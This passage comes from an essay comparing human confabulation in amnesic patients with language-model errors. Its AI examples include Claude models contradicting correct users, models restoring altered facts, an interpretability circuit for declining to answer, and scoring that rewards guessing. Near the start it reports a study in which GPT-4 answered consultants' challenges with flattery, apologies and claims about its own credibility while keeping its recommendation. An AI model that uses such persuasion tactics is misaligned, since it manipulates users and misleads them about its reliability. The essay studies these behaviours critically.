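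A study of management consultants comes closer to Henry's situation. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

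When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and other material to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort and transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questioning led to a wider range of tactics, including claims about its own credibility. One reply contained an apology for the confusion, followed by a statement that the user had not provided any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

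Apologising without changing the conclusion is close to apologising and then using the old error. But the study is less clear on this than the name suggests. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer, and notes that the model dates from 2023. If several brands were defensible choices, the model was not necessarily wrong to keep to one. Accounts of the study also differ on its size, perhaps because only 72 of a larger group tried to check the model's work. Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives 244 consultants.

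Another difficulty is that many of the consultants' challenges were worded as requests for clarification or justification, so a model that responds with more arguments for its recommendation is doing what they asked. Bortolotti notes a similar ambiguity when people are asked "Why did you choose this?" The question can be a request for the real cause of a choice or for good reasons in its favour, and someone who interprets it the second way will offer reasons that had nothing to do with the choice.

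Like Konishi, the researchers blame training that rewards engagement, and they also studied only one model. A further study could at least measure how much of the defence came from the question, by having some consultants ask for a justification and others ask for the strongest case against the recommendation.

### Whether a defence needs a feeling of rightness

Henry admitted that four months sounded strange and heard the true figure, but he still believed the answer was four months. This is hard to explain without something like a feeling of rightness, because his only arguments for the claim were ones he made up as he went along.

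There is a simpler explanation for why a model defends a false claim. When a user asks it to explain a claim it has made, the context contains both the claim and the question. In the text models learn from, people usually answer such a question by explaining or defending their claim. A model that continues the conversation in the most likely way would do the same, whether or not it internally represents the claim as correct.

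Healthy people can also give reasons without knowing the real ones. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Bortolotti discusses, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by features such as softness or colour. This shows that a convincing defence is poor evidence of where the original answer came from. The shoppers presumably believed their explanations, so the experiment does not show that a defence can be made without belief.

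The film study gives some support to the simpler explanation. DeepSeek and Gemini rejected a statement in one conversation and praised it as a great scene in another. If a stable sense of correctness had governed their replies, they should have judged the statement the same way both times. The models may have no such sense, or it may have little influence once a user speaks fondly of the scene. Experiments that measure confidence inside models can help distinguish these possibilities.

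Claude, Grok and GPT-5 usually kept their earlier verdicts in the same test, although they too produce text one token at a time. A model can therefore continue a conversation consistently without agreeing with the user. The most likely reply depends on how developers trained the model, but nobody has yet established why some models keep their verdicts more often than others.

A more direct test would be to insert a false statement into the model's earlier replies, one that it rejects when asked separately, and then ask it to explain the statement. If the model defended the inserted statement as readily as its own mistakes, its defence could not depend on having felt that the statement was right when first producing it.

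## Patients who keep acting on memories that events contradict

Henry only talked about his four-month marriage, but two of Schnider's patients in Geneva acted on their false memories for weeks, although nothing around them matched those memories. One was a retired psychiatrist admitted with a ruptured aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery. According to Schnider, she was convinced that she worked at the clinic and repeatedly left therapy sessions because she thought she had to see patients.

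The other was a 38-year-old lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain areas involved in memory and emotion. *Behaviorally spontaneous confabulation in limbic encephalitis* (Nahum, Ptak and colleagues, 2010) describes how she searched the ward for her colleagues and files, and left her room at night to prepare work at the office. She tried to leave the hospital so often that staff gave her a magnetic wristband that locked the doors and the lift when she came near.

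Four weeks after the patient arrived in rehabilitation, Schnider, wearing a white coat, interviewed her in her hospital room. She told him they were in court for a divorce case and he was a judge. When he mentioned the coat, she still said he was a judge. He then showed her his badge, which gave his title as professor and chief physician. She read it out and, when he asked what it meant, answered, "That you're not a judge." But she then concluded that he was a colleague who checked the quality of her work. Shortly afterwards she was back in the corridor looking for her partners.

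She could therefore read the evidence and draw one correct conclusion from it, but this did not help. Schnider's explanation is that her reality filtering had failed. Without that filtering, nothing marks a memory of going to court as past, so it feels like a current obligation.

### A picture test with two runs

The main evidence for reality filtering comes from a simple test. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 patients with severe amnesia, six of whom had acted on their confabulations. One of the six, whose children were all adults, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to feed her little boy.

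In the test, a patient sees a series of 120 drawings of ordinary things, one at a time, and says for each whether it has already appeared. Eight drawings recur and the rest appear once, making 40 repetitions and 80 first appearances. An hour later the patient does a second run with the same drawings, but different ones repeat. The examiner asks the patient to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the second.

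A much shortened version, with three drawings, looks like this:

| Run | Drawing | Correct answer to "already seen in this run?" | Answer from familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | boat | no | no |
| First | key | no | no |
| First | dog | no | no |
| First | boat | yes | yes |
| Second | key | no | yes (wrong) |
| Second | dog | no | yes (wrong) |
| Second | boat | no | yes (wrong) |
| Second | key | yes | yes |

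In the first run, a drawing looks familiar only if it has already appeared in the test, so a person can rely on familiarity. In the second run, every drawing looks familiar from the start. To reject the key the first time it comes up, the person has to sense that it is familiar from the first run, an hour ago.

The first run did not distinguish the confabulating patients from the other amnesic patients, and some of them scored in the normal range. The second run did distinguish the five of the six confabulating patients who took it. Each had a larger rise in false "yes" answers than any other amnesic patient or any healthy person. The amnesic patients who did not act on false memories were no more prone to this rise than healthy people.

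To measure the rise, the researchers divide the false "yes" answers in each run by the number of repetitions that the patient recognised (the hits), and subtract the first ratio from the second:

confusion = (false "yes" answers in run 2 / hits in run 2) − (false "yes" answers in run 1 / hits in run 1).

In the group's studies, patients who act on false memories score 0.3 or more and other people score less. The lawyer had 16 false answers and 28 hits in the first run, then 19 false answers and 13 hits in the second. Her score was 19/13 − 16/28, or 0.89. Most of that score comes from the drop in hits. If she had recognised 28 repetitions again, the same 19 false answers would have given her a score of only 0.11. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that her pattern was unusual, and her case is weaker support for the theory than such a high score would normally be.

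The group result does not depend on her, however. According to Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*, a second study in 1999 compared six patients who acted on invented stories with 12 similarly amnesic patients who did not, and found signs that the first group activated too many memories rather than too few. In the 2012 study by Nahum and colleagues, the ten patients who acted on false memories scored 0.52 on average, and the others scored 0.18.

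The score also tracks how well patients know where they are, what day it is and why they are in hospital. *Disorientation in amnesia*, a 1996 study of 21 amnesic patients, found a correlation of 0.90 between orientation and confusion across the two runs, compared with 0.54 between orientation and the ability to learn new material. Patients may therefore lose track of time more because older memories feel as current as recent ones than because they have stored nothing about today.

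Schnider himself describes the test's limits. A patient who stores nothing from the first run cannot confuse it with the second. The test may also predict poorly when researchers select patients by a single cause of brain damage instead of matching them for severity of amnesia. It does not predict confabulation in general, because only a fairly small share of the patients who give false answers in conversation fail it.

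### The signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds

Healthy people find the second run easy. Liverani and colleagues tested 19 adults, using photographs instead of drawings. The adults correctly rejected 96–97% of the photographs on their first appearance in the second run, compared with 98–99% in the first. On average, they took only about 20 to 40 milliseconds longer to answer in the second run, which suggests that they weren't relying on slow, deliberate checking.

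Scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity support this. In healthy people, almost every kind of picture in the test produces a negative voltage over the front of the head 200 to 300 milliseconds after it appears. The exception is a picture appearing for the first time in the second run, which is the kind the patients wrongly accept. Differences linked to recognising a picture come later, at around 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain sorts a memory as current or not current before the person knows exactly what the memory is.

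This resembles Moscovitch's feeling of rightness, which also comes before any deliberate check. But in Moscovitch's theory the early process judges whether a memory is correct, while in Schnider's it judges whether the memory applies now. The psychiatrist's memory of having patients to see was correct, but it came from her working life and no longer applied.

The recordings come from healthy people, so they show when the sorting normally happens but not that it fails in patients. Schnider labels his diagram of the failure hypothetical. The evidence linking the sorting to the patients is anatomical. His group overlaid brain scans of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months, and the damage overlapped most in the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Healthy people activate the same area during repeated runs of the test, whereas in a first run they activate the region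 around the hippocampus, a structure in the inner temporal lobe that is essential for forming new memories.

Only a minority of people with a typical orbitofrontal injury keep acting for long on memories that events contradict, so the injury alone is not enough to cause the condition. Nobody knows what protects the others. Nearly all patients who develop the condition after such an injury eventually recover, though it may take many months.

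*Recovery from spontaneous confabulations parallels recovery of temporal confusion in memory* (2000) followed patients over the long term. Schnider reports that when an individual patient could again tell the two runs apart, the confabulations and inappropriate acts also stopped and the patient became oriented. This is better evidence than a difference between groups, because it compares each patient with their own earlier state. But both changes may have occurred because the brain as a whole was healing.

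### Learning that something no longer happens

The filter needs a way to identify outdated memories. Schnider proposes that the brain uses extinction, the ability to drop an expectation that is no longer fulfilled. A laboratory animal that has learned to choose one of two objects for food normally stops choosing it when the food stops coming. The lawyer kept expecting to find judges and colleagues despite never finding them.

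Animal research points to the same part of the brain. Monkeys with damage to the rear inner orbitofrontal cortex have a specific problem with extinction, which damage elsewhere in the prefrontal lobes does not cause. The area also contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider hypothesizes that the human brain also uses this signal to mark memories that don't apply to the present.

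Nahum, Ptak and colleagues tested this in 25 patients who had had a first brain injury (*Disorientation, confabulation, and extinction capacity*, 2009). Seventeen had severe amnesia, 14 had orbitofrontal damage, and six had both. Five patients, including the lawyer, acted on false memories.

The task works as follows:

1. The patient sees two faces on a screen and picks the one that will have a target on its nose, such as a spider.
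2. The target keeps appearing on the same face, so the patient learns to pick that face.
3. After four to six correct choices, the patient picks the usual face and the target is missing. This means it has moved to the other face.
4. On the next trial the patient should switch.

Patients can make two kinds of error. They can abandon the right face for no reason, which shows that they failed to learn the association, or stay with the old face after the target has gone missing, which shows that they failed to drop it. The lawyer made the first error on 11.6% of occasions and the second on 65%.

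The five differed from the other patients in how well they could drop the association, but not in how well they could learn it. Across the whole group, failures to drop it explained 66% of the variation in how well oriented the patients were, while failures to learn it explained 17%.

The 2012 study by Nahum and colleagues used a similar task, with a black disk in place of the spider. The ten patients who acted on false memories stayed with the old face after 74% of the trials in which the disk went missing, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. The study doesn't fully independently confirm the earlier one, because ten of its 29 patients had taken part in both. Its results are also harder to interpret, because this time the patients who acted on false memories also made significantly more errors in learning the association, though that difference was much smaller, and they remembered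 less of a word list after a delay.

Still, poor memory probably doesn't explain the 74%. A block of 60 trials took about six minutes, so the patient had seen the empty nose only a few seconds before choosing again. All the patients could also repeat at least five digits, which requires holding information for about that long.

A drug experiment adds some indirect support. Dopamine neurons briefly fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, so extra dopamine might interfere with that signal. Healthy people who took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, gave more false "yes" answers in a very hard version of the picture test than people who took risperidone, which blocks dopamine.

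Failed extinction explains why a patient keeps a false expectation, but not which expectation the patient has. The lawyer's ideas changed. For about two weeks in spring she was convinced that her brother was waiting to go skiing with her, and she walked up and down the ward looking for him. She then looked for her badminton partner for a week before returning to her legal work. A failure to drop expectations does not by itself predict that one will replace another. Schnider accepts that a wish to fill gaps in memory may help determine the content of such ideas, while the missing filter explains why patients act on them.

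### Amnesia combined with poor executive control

A competing explanation, which doesn't require a special filter, is that patients confabulate because they have both amnesia and poor executive control. Executive control is the set of abilities that people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress unsuitable responses. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* calls this the "dual-lesion" hypothesis because it requires both frontal damage and amnesia. On this hypothesis, the lawyer forgot what she had learned about the hospital and could not stop herself from following the first idea that came to mind.

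Supporters of the executive-control account cite several studies of mixed groups of people with brain damage, which found more confabulation in those with worse executive control. They also cite some individual patients who stopped confabulating as their executive control improved. This evidence from recovery has the same form and the same weakness as Schnider's, so recovery cannot be used to decide between the accounts.

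Comparisons between equally amnesic patients are more informative. In the 1996 study, Schnider and colleagues asked both groups to list words, invent designs, and name the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. The patients who acted on false memories did no worse than the others. But the groups had only six and ten patients, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

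The larger study in 2012 did find a difference in executive functions. Its patients took the trail-making test, in which they first join numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time the second part takes measures mental flexibility, and it was significantly longer for patients who acted on false memories. Schnider nevertheless cites this study among those in which executive functions did not differ between the groups.

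The same measure best predicted false answers to questions. Among the 19 patients who completed a questionnaire about their lives and general knowledge, it explained 70% of the variation in how many confabulations they gave. Failure to switch faces best predicted whether patients acted on false memories. Combined with delayed recall of a word list, it correctly classified all ten patients who did so and 89% of the rest. Those figures probably overstate the accuracy of this method, because the researchers derived the classification rule from the same patients they then classified.

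Executive control therefore seems to matter most for provoked confabulation. A patient like the lawyer is harder to explain with the dual-lesion account. She was slow to find words and poor at planning, but she did well on the ink-colour test and showed no general tendency to repeat responses. She also produced no confabulations on Moscovitch's cue-word test of strategic retrieval, although his own confabulating patients had produced many.

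### Dalla Barba's sense of personal time

Dalla Barba and La Corte reject both explanations. They argue that poor executive control is neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation, and that theories of filtering and monitoring treat the frontal lobes like a little person who inspects memories and decides which are true. They instead describe confabulation as a disturbance of temporal consciousness, their term for the experience of having a personal past, being in a personal present and expecting a personal future.

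Patients with severe amnesia may still know a good deal about time in general. They may know who was president in the past and suggest what medical breakthroughs the next ten years might bring, but be unable to recall a single meal or picture their next one. Dalla Barba and La Corte think that these patients have lost their temporal consciousness, the awareness of their own past and future. They think that confabulating patients still have it but that it works wrongly, so they take routines from an earlier life for things that happened yesterday or will happen this afternoon.

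Their main evidence is that confabulations often concern the present and the future as well as the past. Dalla Barba's set of questions brought out all three kinds in 20 patients with different injuries. One patient told the examiner he was looking forward to the end of the session because he had to buy clothes, then tried to leave, saying a taxi was waiting downstairs.

The second argument is anatomical. Dalla Barba and La Corte place temporal consciousness in the hippocampus. They hold that patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides never confabulate, and they cite a review of 79 confabulating patients in which none had hippocampal damage. But Schnider writes that even extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation. The lawyer had inflammation in the hippocampus on both sides, though Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that it was only mild on the right. Their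 theory can explain her case because it requires only that part of the hippocampus be preserved. That also makes the theory hard to refute, since few patients have lost the hippocampus completely on both sides.

Critics of reality filtering raise two direct objections. First, they find it hard to see how the brain could verify a memory, such as having eaten at a restaurant last night, in 200 to 300 milliseconds. If Schnider is right, however, the early signal only marks whether the memory applies now and does not verify anything about the dinner. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the picture test measures confusion between events less than an hour or so apart, while patients confuse the present with periods that ended years ago. Schnider himself says it is an open question what makes a memory from real life, with its sights, sounds and touch, count as current.

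The lawyer's case is also hard to explain with the personal-time account. She confabulated about the day before, her present situation and her plans for the afternoon, but not about her more distant past. When asked about it, she mostly said "I don't know", and the events she described in the cue-word test, largely from childhood, contained no confabulations. Schnider also cites a patient with Korsakoff syndrome whose confabulations concerned only the future. If a single faculty handled all of personal time, damage to it should not affect some periods and spare others, although it might if the patient had too few old memories left to distort.

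The two accounts are partly compatible, as Schnider says. Dalla Barba's is mainly about which memories come up, and it does little to explain why the absence of a taxi or a courtroom does not change the patient's mind. The extinction hypothesis explains this specifically, and an experiment supports it. However, in *What does extinction have to do with confabulation?*, Schnider, Nahum and Ptak (2017) restrict the hypothesis to patients who act on false memories after sudden damage to a limited area of the brain, and exclude those who confuse reality because of dementia. The Geneva group still relied on the same two tasks in 2022, when it summarised the condition in *Flexible adjustment of anticipations in human outcome processing*.

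### What telling the patient leaves unchanged

Correction often fails with confabulating patients partly because they forget it. But other patients with equally severe amnesia do not act on false memories, for example by setting off for work.

If Schnider is right, a spoken correction gives the patient a new fact without marking the old memory as out of date. The lawyer accepted that the man in front of her was not a judge, but her memory of having cases to prepare still felt current, so she decided he had another job in the same office. The mother who wanted to feed her little boy was regularly upset when people told her that her children had grown up, presumably because this contradicted something that felt as real to her as the nurse did.

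Knowing that some of her memories were unreliable did not help the lawyer recognize which ones were false either. She cried about her poor memory and complained, "Everything is mixed up in my head", but remained convinced that the hospital staff were her colleagues.

Discussing a false memory may make the problem worse. Schnider proposes that the brain stores a thought again each time it comes up, along with a mark of whether it is real. Without the mark, a patient could later remember a conversation about an imaginary court hearing as the hearing itself. His group has seen patients recall events they had only talked about as if they had lived through them, but has not measured how often arguing with a patient causes this.

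None of these experiments compared spoken corrections with other kinds. The closest is the 2012 face task, in which the researchers told patients in advance that the disk would sometimes be missing because it had moved to the other face. Although the ten patients who acted on false memories had heard this and had just seen the empty nose, they chose the same face again in about three cases out of four.

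Another patient was so suspicious of the second run of the picture test that he answered "no" to every drawing. He therefore gave no false "yes" answers, but he also missed every real repetition. When the examiners repeated the test and told him that recognising real repetitions would count too, he began to confuse the two runs, as the other patients had.

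## Habits, familiar facts and guesses as sources of false answers

The psychiatrist who left therapy to see patients and the lawyer who searched the ward for her files were both following the routines of their working lives. Gianfranco Dalla Barba, who explains confabulation as a disturbance of the sense of personal time, thinks routines are the most common source of confabulations. When asked what they did yesterday, confabulating patients in hospital commonly say they went to work, or had dinner at home "as usual".

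The source of a false answer affects what happens after someone corrects it. A habit or a well-known fact remains after the correction and can produce the same answer again. A guess based on almost nothing may be different each time.

### The Confabulation Battery

Dalla Barba's main instrument is the Confabulation Battery, a set of 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 areas. Some ask about the patient's own life, such as their address, particular events and plans for tomorrow. Others test knowledge of word meanings, history and the news, or ask what is likely to happen in the wider world. Two areas consist of questions, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living, that healthy people answer with "I don't know", which counts as the correct answer.

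Raters sort the other answers into right, wrong and confabulated. They use fixed limits for dates. For example, a wrong year counts as a confabulation only if it is more than five years out. For other questions they use their judgement. When a patient who was in hospital and in a wheelchair said he was going to work the next day, they counted this as a confabulation about the future.

In *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (2016), Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues gave the battery twice to 13 patients with amnesia, on average about a year apart. The patients produced 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second (about 22% and 18% of all answers), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both times they confabulated most about particular events in their own lives. The table gives the main kinds of confabulation.

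| Kind of confabulation | What the patient reports | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | A routine, as if it were one particular event | 37% | 36% |
| Misplacement | A true event in the wrong time or place | 19% | 19% |
| Fabrication | A plausible event with no recognisable source | 18% | 20% |
| Confusion | A mixture of related events or of family members | 18% | 20% |

An earlier study by the same group, *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia* (La Corte, Serra and colleagues, 2010), classified 424 confabulations and found a larger share of habits. Habits made up 62% of confabulations in eight confabulating patients with amnesia and 42% in ten people with mild Alzheimer's disease. They were the largest category in both studies, but in the later one nearly two thirds of confabulations had some other source. The category is also broad, because for questions about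 general knowledge it includes well-known public events that a patient gives in place of the right one.

Dalla Barba and La Corte explain the pattern in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. A single event leaves a fragile trace in the brain, while a daily routine leaves a stable one. If brain damage destroys the fragile traces or cuts off access to them, a patient who tries to remember yesterday finds only the stable ones, and experiences a routine as the memory of a particular day. For example, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome was asked how her illness began, and her answer would have seemed plausible to anyone who did not know her age. She said that she had had a sore throat and could not go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

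An experiment by the same group supports this account. Patients studied some items once and others four times, then took a recognition test. Confabulating patients tended to say they had seen the repeated items only once, whereas other patients with amnesia did not. The more often patients made this mistake, the more habits they reported as events on the battery. Burgess and McNeil, who described a patient with the same tendency in 1999, attributed it to poor executive control instead. Four of the 13 patients in the 2016 study did badly on a short test of executive functions, but they confabulated no more than the rest. This is only weak evidence against Burgess and McNeil's explanation because it comes from so few patients.

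The 2016 study also found that when patients had confabulated in reply to a question, they confabulated again in reply to the same question a year later 44.7% of the time. Of these repeated confabulations, 72.9% were of the same kind as before. If confabulations had been distributed randomly across questions, only about 18% would have recurred. Part of the excess must be due to the questions, since those about personal events attract more confabulations from everyone, but a lasting habit would also produce this persistence. The researchers did not test what happens when someone corrects the answer in between.

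### Questions that nobody could answer

For a long time, the most common explanation of confabulation was that patients make things up to cover gaps in memory, and the 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual described it that way. If patients filled gaps indiscriminately, they should confabulate most when asked unanswerable questions, because nobody knows the answers.

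The patients in Dalla Barba's study correctly replied "I don't know" to unanswerable questions about as reliably as they gave basic facts about themselves, the questions they otherwise answered best. However, they confabulated more often on unanswerable questions than when they defined words or said where they were. This is partly a result of the scoring, because a poor definition can count as merely wrong, whereas almost any answer to an unanswerable question counts as a confabulation.

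In a 1996 study, Schnider and colleagues tested gap-filling in 16 patients with amnesia. They mixed 15 questions about real people, places and words with 15 about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions. The patients who acted on false memories answered 3.2 and the other patients 1.1, but the differences were not statistically significant.

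The averages conceal large differences between patients. Nine of the 15 who took the test answered none of the fake questions. Of the five patients who acted on false memories, two answered none and one answered one, and the published figures imply that the other two answered seven and eight. With such small groups, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups are alike. The nine patients who answered none are better evidence, because they show that people can have severe amnesia, and in two cases also act on false memories, without making up answers to whatever they are asked.

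Schnider and colleagues propose a different origin for the false words that patients produce in memory tests. They suggest that some patients search their damaged memory more broadly and bring up more of everything, true and false. Patients who produced more false words also recalled more of the real words after a delay, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation depends on few people, because 11 of the 16 patients recalled no real words at all after the delay. If it holds, a patient who stopped producing false words would also recall fewer real ones.

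Some patients do answer unanswerable questions. Kopelman's (2023) *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes C, a 61-year-old man who had been drinking a bottle of whisky a day. He gave the year as 1976, about three decades too early, and said his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited every week. C gave five false answers to the unanswerable questions about his own life, compared with an average of 2.0 for two healthy people.

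C is a weaker exception than that figure suggests. Another patient in the comparison, who had damage to both frontal lobes but did not confabulate in daily life, also scored five. C falsely answered that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held 30 years earlier. He seems to have filled that gap in his memory with a habit, as Dalla Barba would predict. His claim that Marilyn Monroe's father was a chauffeur looks more like a guess.

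In one of two larger studies of Korsakoff syndrome, *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008) interviewed 42 patients, who confabulated more than healthy people and did so most about their own lives. This fits the habit account, but the study did not test whether patients fill gaps. In the other, Van Damme and d'Ydewalle (2010) gave the Confabulation Battery to a large group of patients with long-standing Korsakoff syndrome, who confabulated mainly on questions about events in their lives and questions with no known answer. This is the clearest evidence that some patients fill gaps.

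The same study suggests that familiarity may not explain every false answer. The patients also studied lists of related words and were tested on which words they recognised. In this test, healthy people often falsely recognise a word that wasn't on the list but sums up its theme, such as "sleep" after "bed", "rest" and "dream". Patients who confabulated more than others accepted more unrelated new words but fewer of these theme words. If they had simply fallen back on whatever was most strongly associated with the question, they should have accepted more of both.

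Dalla Barba and La Corte also allow for something close to gap-filling. They suggest that when no habit fits, a patient infers the most plausible explanation of the present situation. One of their patients, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that he, too, needed a scan. No habit could have supplied this story. Some patients therefore fill a gap when the situation calls for an explanation, though they do not fill every gap they meet.

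### When a model prefers a better-known version

A language model can also replace a particular fact with something more typical. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a July 2026 study by the blogger shubhamg, examines how Claude models remember an episode of the American sitcom *Seinfeld*. shubhamg ran the study alone, with about 2,250 requests costing around $50, and its strongest results come from a single question.

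In the episode, Jerry denies watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*, and the police officer he is dating has him take a lie detector test. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. The blogger sent Claude Opus 4.8 a hastily typed question that correctly named Jerry. The model replied that the character was George, invented a girlfriend called Gwen for him, and attributed George's best-known line to Jerry.

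The blogger then sent the same message many times to Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, without web search. The first three rows of the table show how often each model wrongly "corrected" the user. The last row shows how often each model wrongly answered a plain question about who took the test.

| What the model received | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The original message, typing errors included | 19 of 30 (63%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
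| The same, with the Claude app's standing instructions | 14 of 30 (47%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Typing errors removed, with the app's instructions | 5 of 30 (17%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| A plain question, with no claim by the user | 1 of 180 (under 1%) | 7 of 90 (8%) |

With thirty runs, the margins of error are wide, roughly 44–80% for Opus 4.8 and 1–22% for Opus 5 in the first row. The ranges do not overlap, so the improvement on this message is real. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on the plain question, mostly when it had the least time to think.

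Opus 4.8 almost always named Jerry when asked plainly, so it had learned the fact. According to shubhamg, it gave the false version because that version was more "fluent", meaning that people have retold it more often or that it suits the character better. George lies in many episodes, and the script includes a joke that beating a lie detector is the sort of thing he would do. This closely resembles a habit confabulation, since in both cases what usually happens displaces what happened once. But Dalla Barba's patients have lost the particular memory or cannot reach it, while Opus 4.8 could answer correctly when the question was worded differently.

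The study does not measure how often either version appears in the training data, and one of its results complicates the explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 also wrongly corrected the user in some runs, but it named Elaine or Kramer, two other characters, and never George. If a popular retelling were the cause, models trained on similar text should give the same wrong answer. The blogger concludes that each model has its own rival version. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any wrong name can count as the rival.

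The effect also seems to be narrow. Models made no errors on five well-established facts when the wording was equally messy. Across fifteen new questions about films, books and television, there was one clear case of a model naming the wrong character, and it was agreeing with a user's false claim. In questions about real people, no model swapped their roles. The nearest parallel came from the sitcom *Arrested Development*, in which a boy sets fire to a banana stand with his father's approval. When the user described this accurately, models insisted in 11 of 16 replies that the father had acted alone, which is how his famous line about the fire makes it sound.

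Grading the replies was also difficult. The blogger first used a program that searched for the names Jerry and George but not Elaine or Kramer, so it marked 12 of Sonnet 5's 13 wrong corrections as right. The blogger then had Claude models grade the replies and checked some of them, which meant that models from one company were grading each other.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never contradicted the original message and appeared to have the right answer in 31 of 36 runs. But when the user asked plainly who took the test, it was wrong all 36 times, naming George 20 times and Elaine 16. In the earlier runs, it had probably just adopted the answer the user supplied.

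These tests show that a model can give a false answer that its weights favour even when the context states the right answer and the model has learned it. Such a model may therefore also repeat its error after a user corrects it with the right name. The rates do not measure how often this happens, because the user in these tests gave the right answer at the start and never objected to the reply.

### Familiar details restored to an altered text

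In the *Seinfeld* case the familiar version was false. Researchers can test the same pull towards the familiar version on a larger scale by reversing this and giving models texts that contradict familiar facts. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names, places and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with plausible wrong ones. Eight models from OpenAI and Meta, none of them recent, then summarised or rephrased the texts or answered questions about them. If a text called Confucius an American philosopher, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake.

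The researchers counted how often a model replaced the altered detail with the original. In summaries, GPT-4o did this for 5.35% of the altered details, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about half as often. Summaries omit many details altogether, so the rate among the details they include must be higher. Within each family, larger models generally restored the original more often, presumably because they have learned more facts that can conflict with the text.

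GPT-4o restored altered details far more often when they appeared early in a text. The rate was 11.81% in the first quarter, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to the beginning, or that Wikipedia articles put their central facts there. Details central to the topic had the highest restoration rate of all, which fits the second explanation.

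Some of these restorations may not come from the weights. An article that calls Confucius American in its first line may still mention Chinese dynasties further down, and a model could work out the original from those clues. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text and no inside knowledge roughly halved the rate. The clues were still in the text, so the drop suggests that stored knowledge caused a good part of the effect.

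The restored details were errors for anyone who has to know what a document says, such as a lawyer checking a witness statement, even though they were true and other readers might welcome them. The same tendency would help a model resist a mistaken correction from a user who misremembers a famous date, but it would also hinder a user whose document contains a correct but little-known date.

### How a familiar name can switch off "I can't answer"

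The library in the earlier example has no famous date that a model could confuse with the correct one, so a model that answers 1911 is probably guessing. Models differ in how readily they guess. When asked plainly who took the lie detector test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, declined to answer all 36 times, while Sonnet 4.6 named a wrong character all 36 times. Neither model seems to have known the answer.

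Researchers at Anthropic found part of the mechanism behind this choice in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how features, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, influence one another on the way to an answer. They describe a circuit that works as follows:

1. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards declining.
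2. If the question contains a name the model recognises, other features that represent a known name or a known answer become active.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, it answered "chess". This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

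The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model had no suitable title. This would also explain why the models tested by Fan and colleagues abstained more often about invented works than about obscure real ones.

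The findings come from a handful of prompts in one model, and the researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also did not test what happens when a user objects. If the account is right, simply telling the model "that is wrong" may do little to restore the default, because the name in the question is still just as familiar.

The patients who gave no answer about Princess Lolita were a little like the model asked about Batkin, which also gave no answer about an unfamiliar name. It is not known whether the brain has anything like the model's circuit.

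### Why test scores reward a guess

A model's tendency to decline by default is useful only if later training preserves it. Kalai and colleagues, who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages declining.

A fact that follows no pattern, such as a person's birthday, can be learned only by encountering it, and some such facts appear just once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and the rest of their argument addresses why it doesn't learn to.

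Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Suppose a model's best guess for the library is 1911, with a 30% chance of being right. Answering 1911 earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing.

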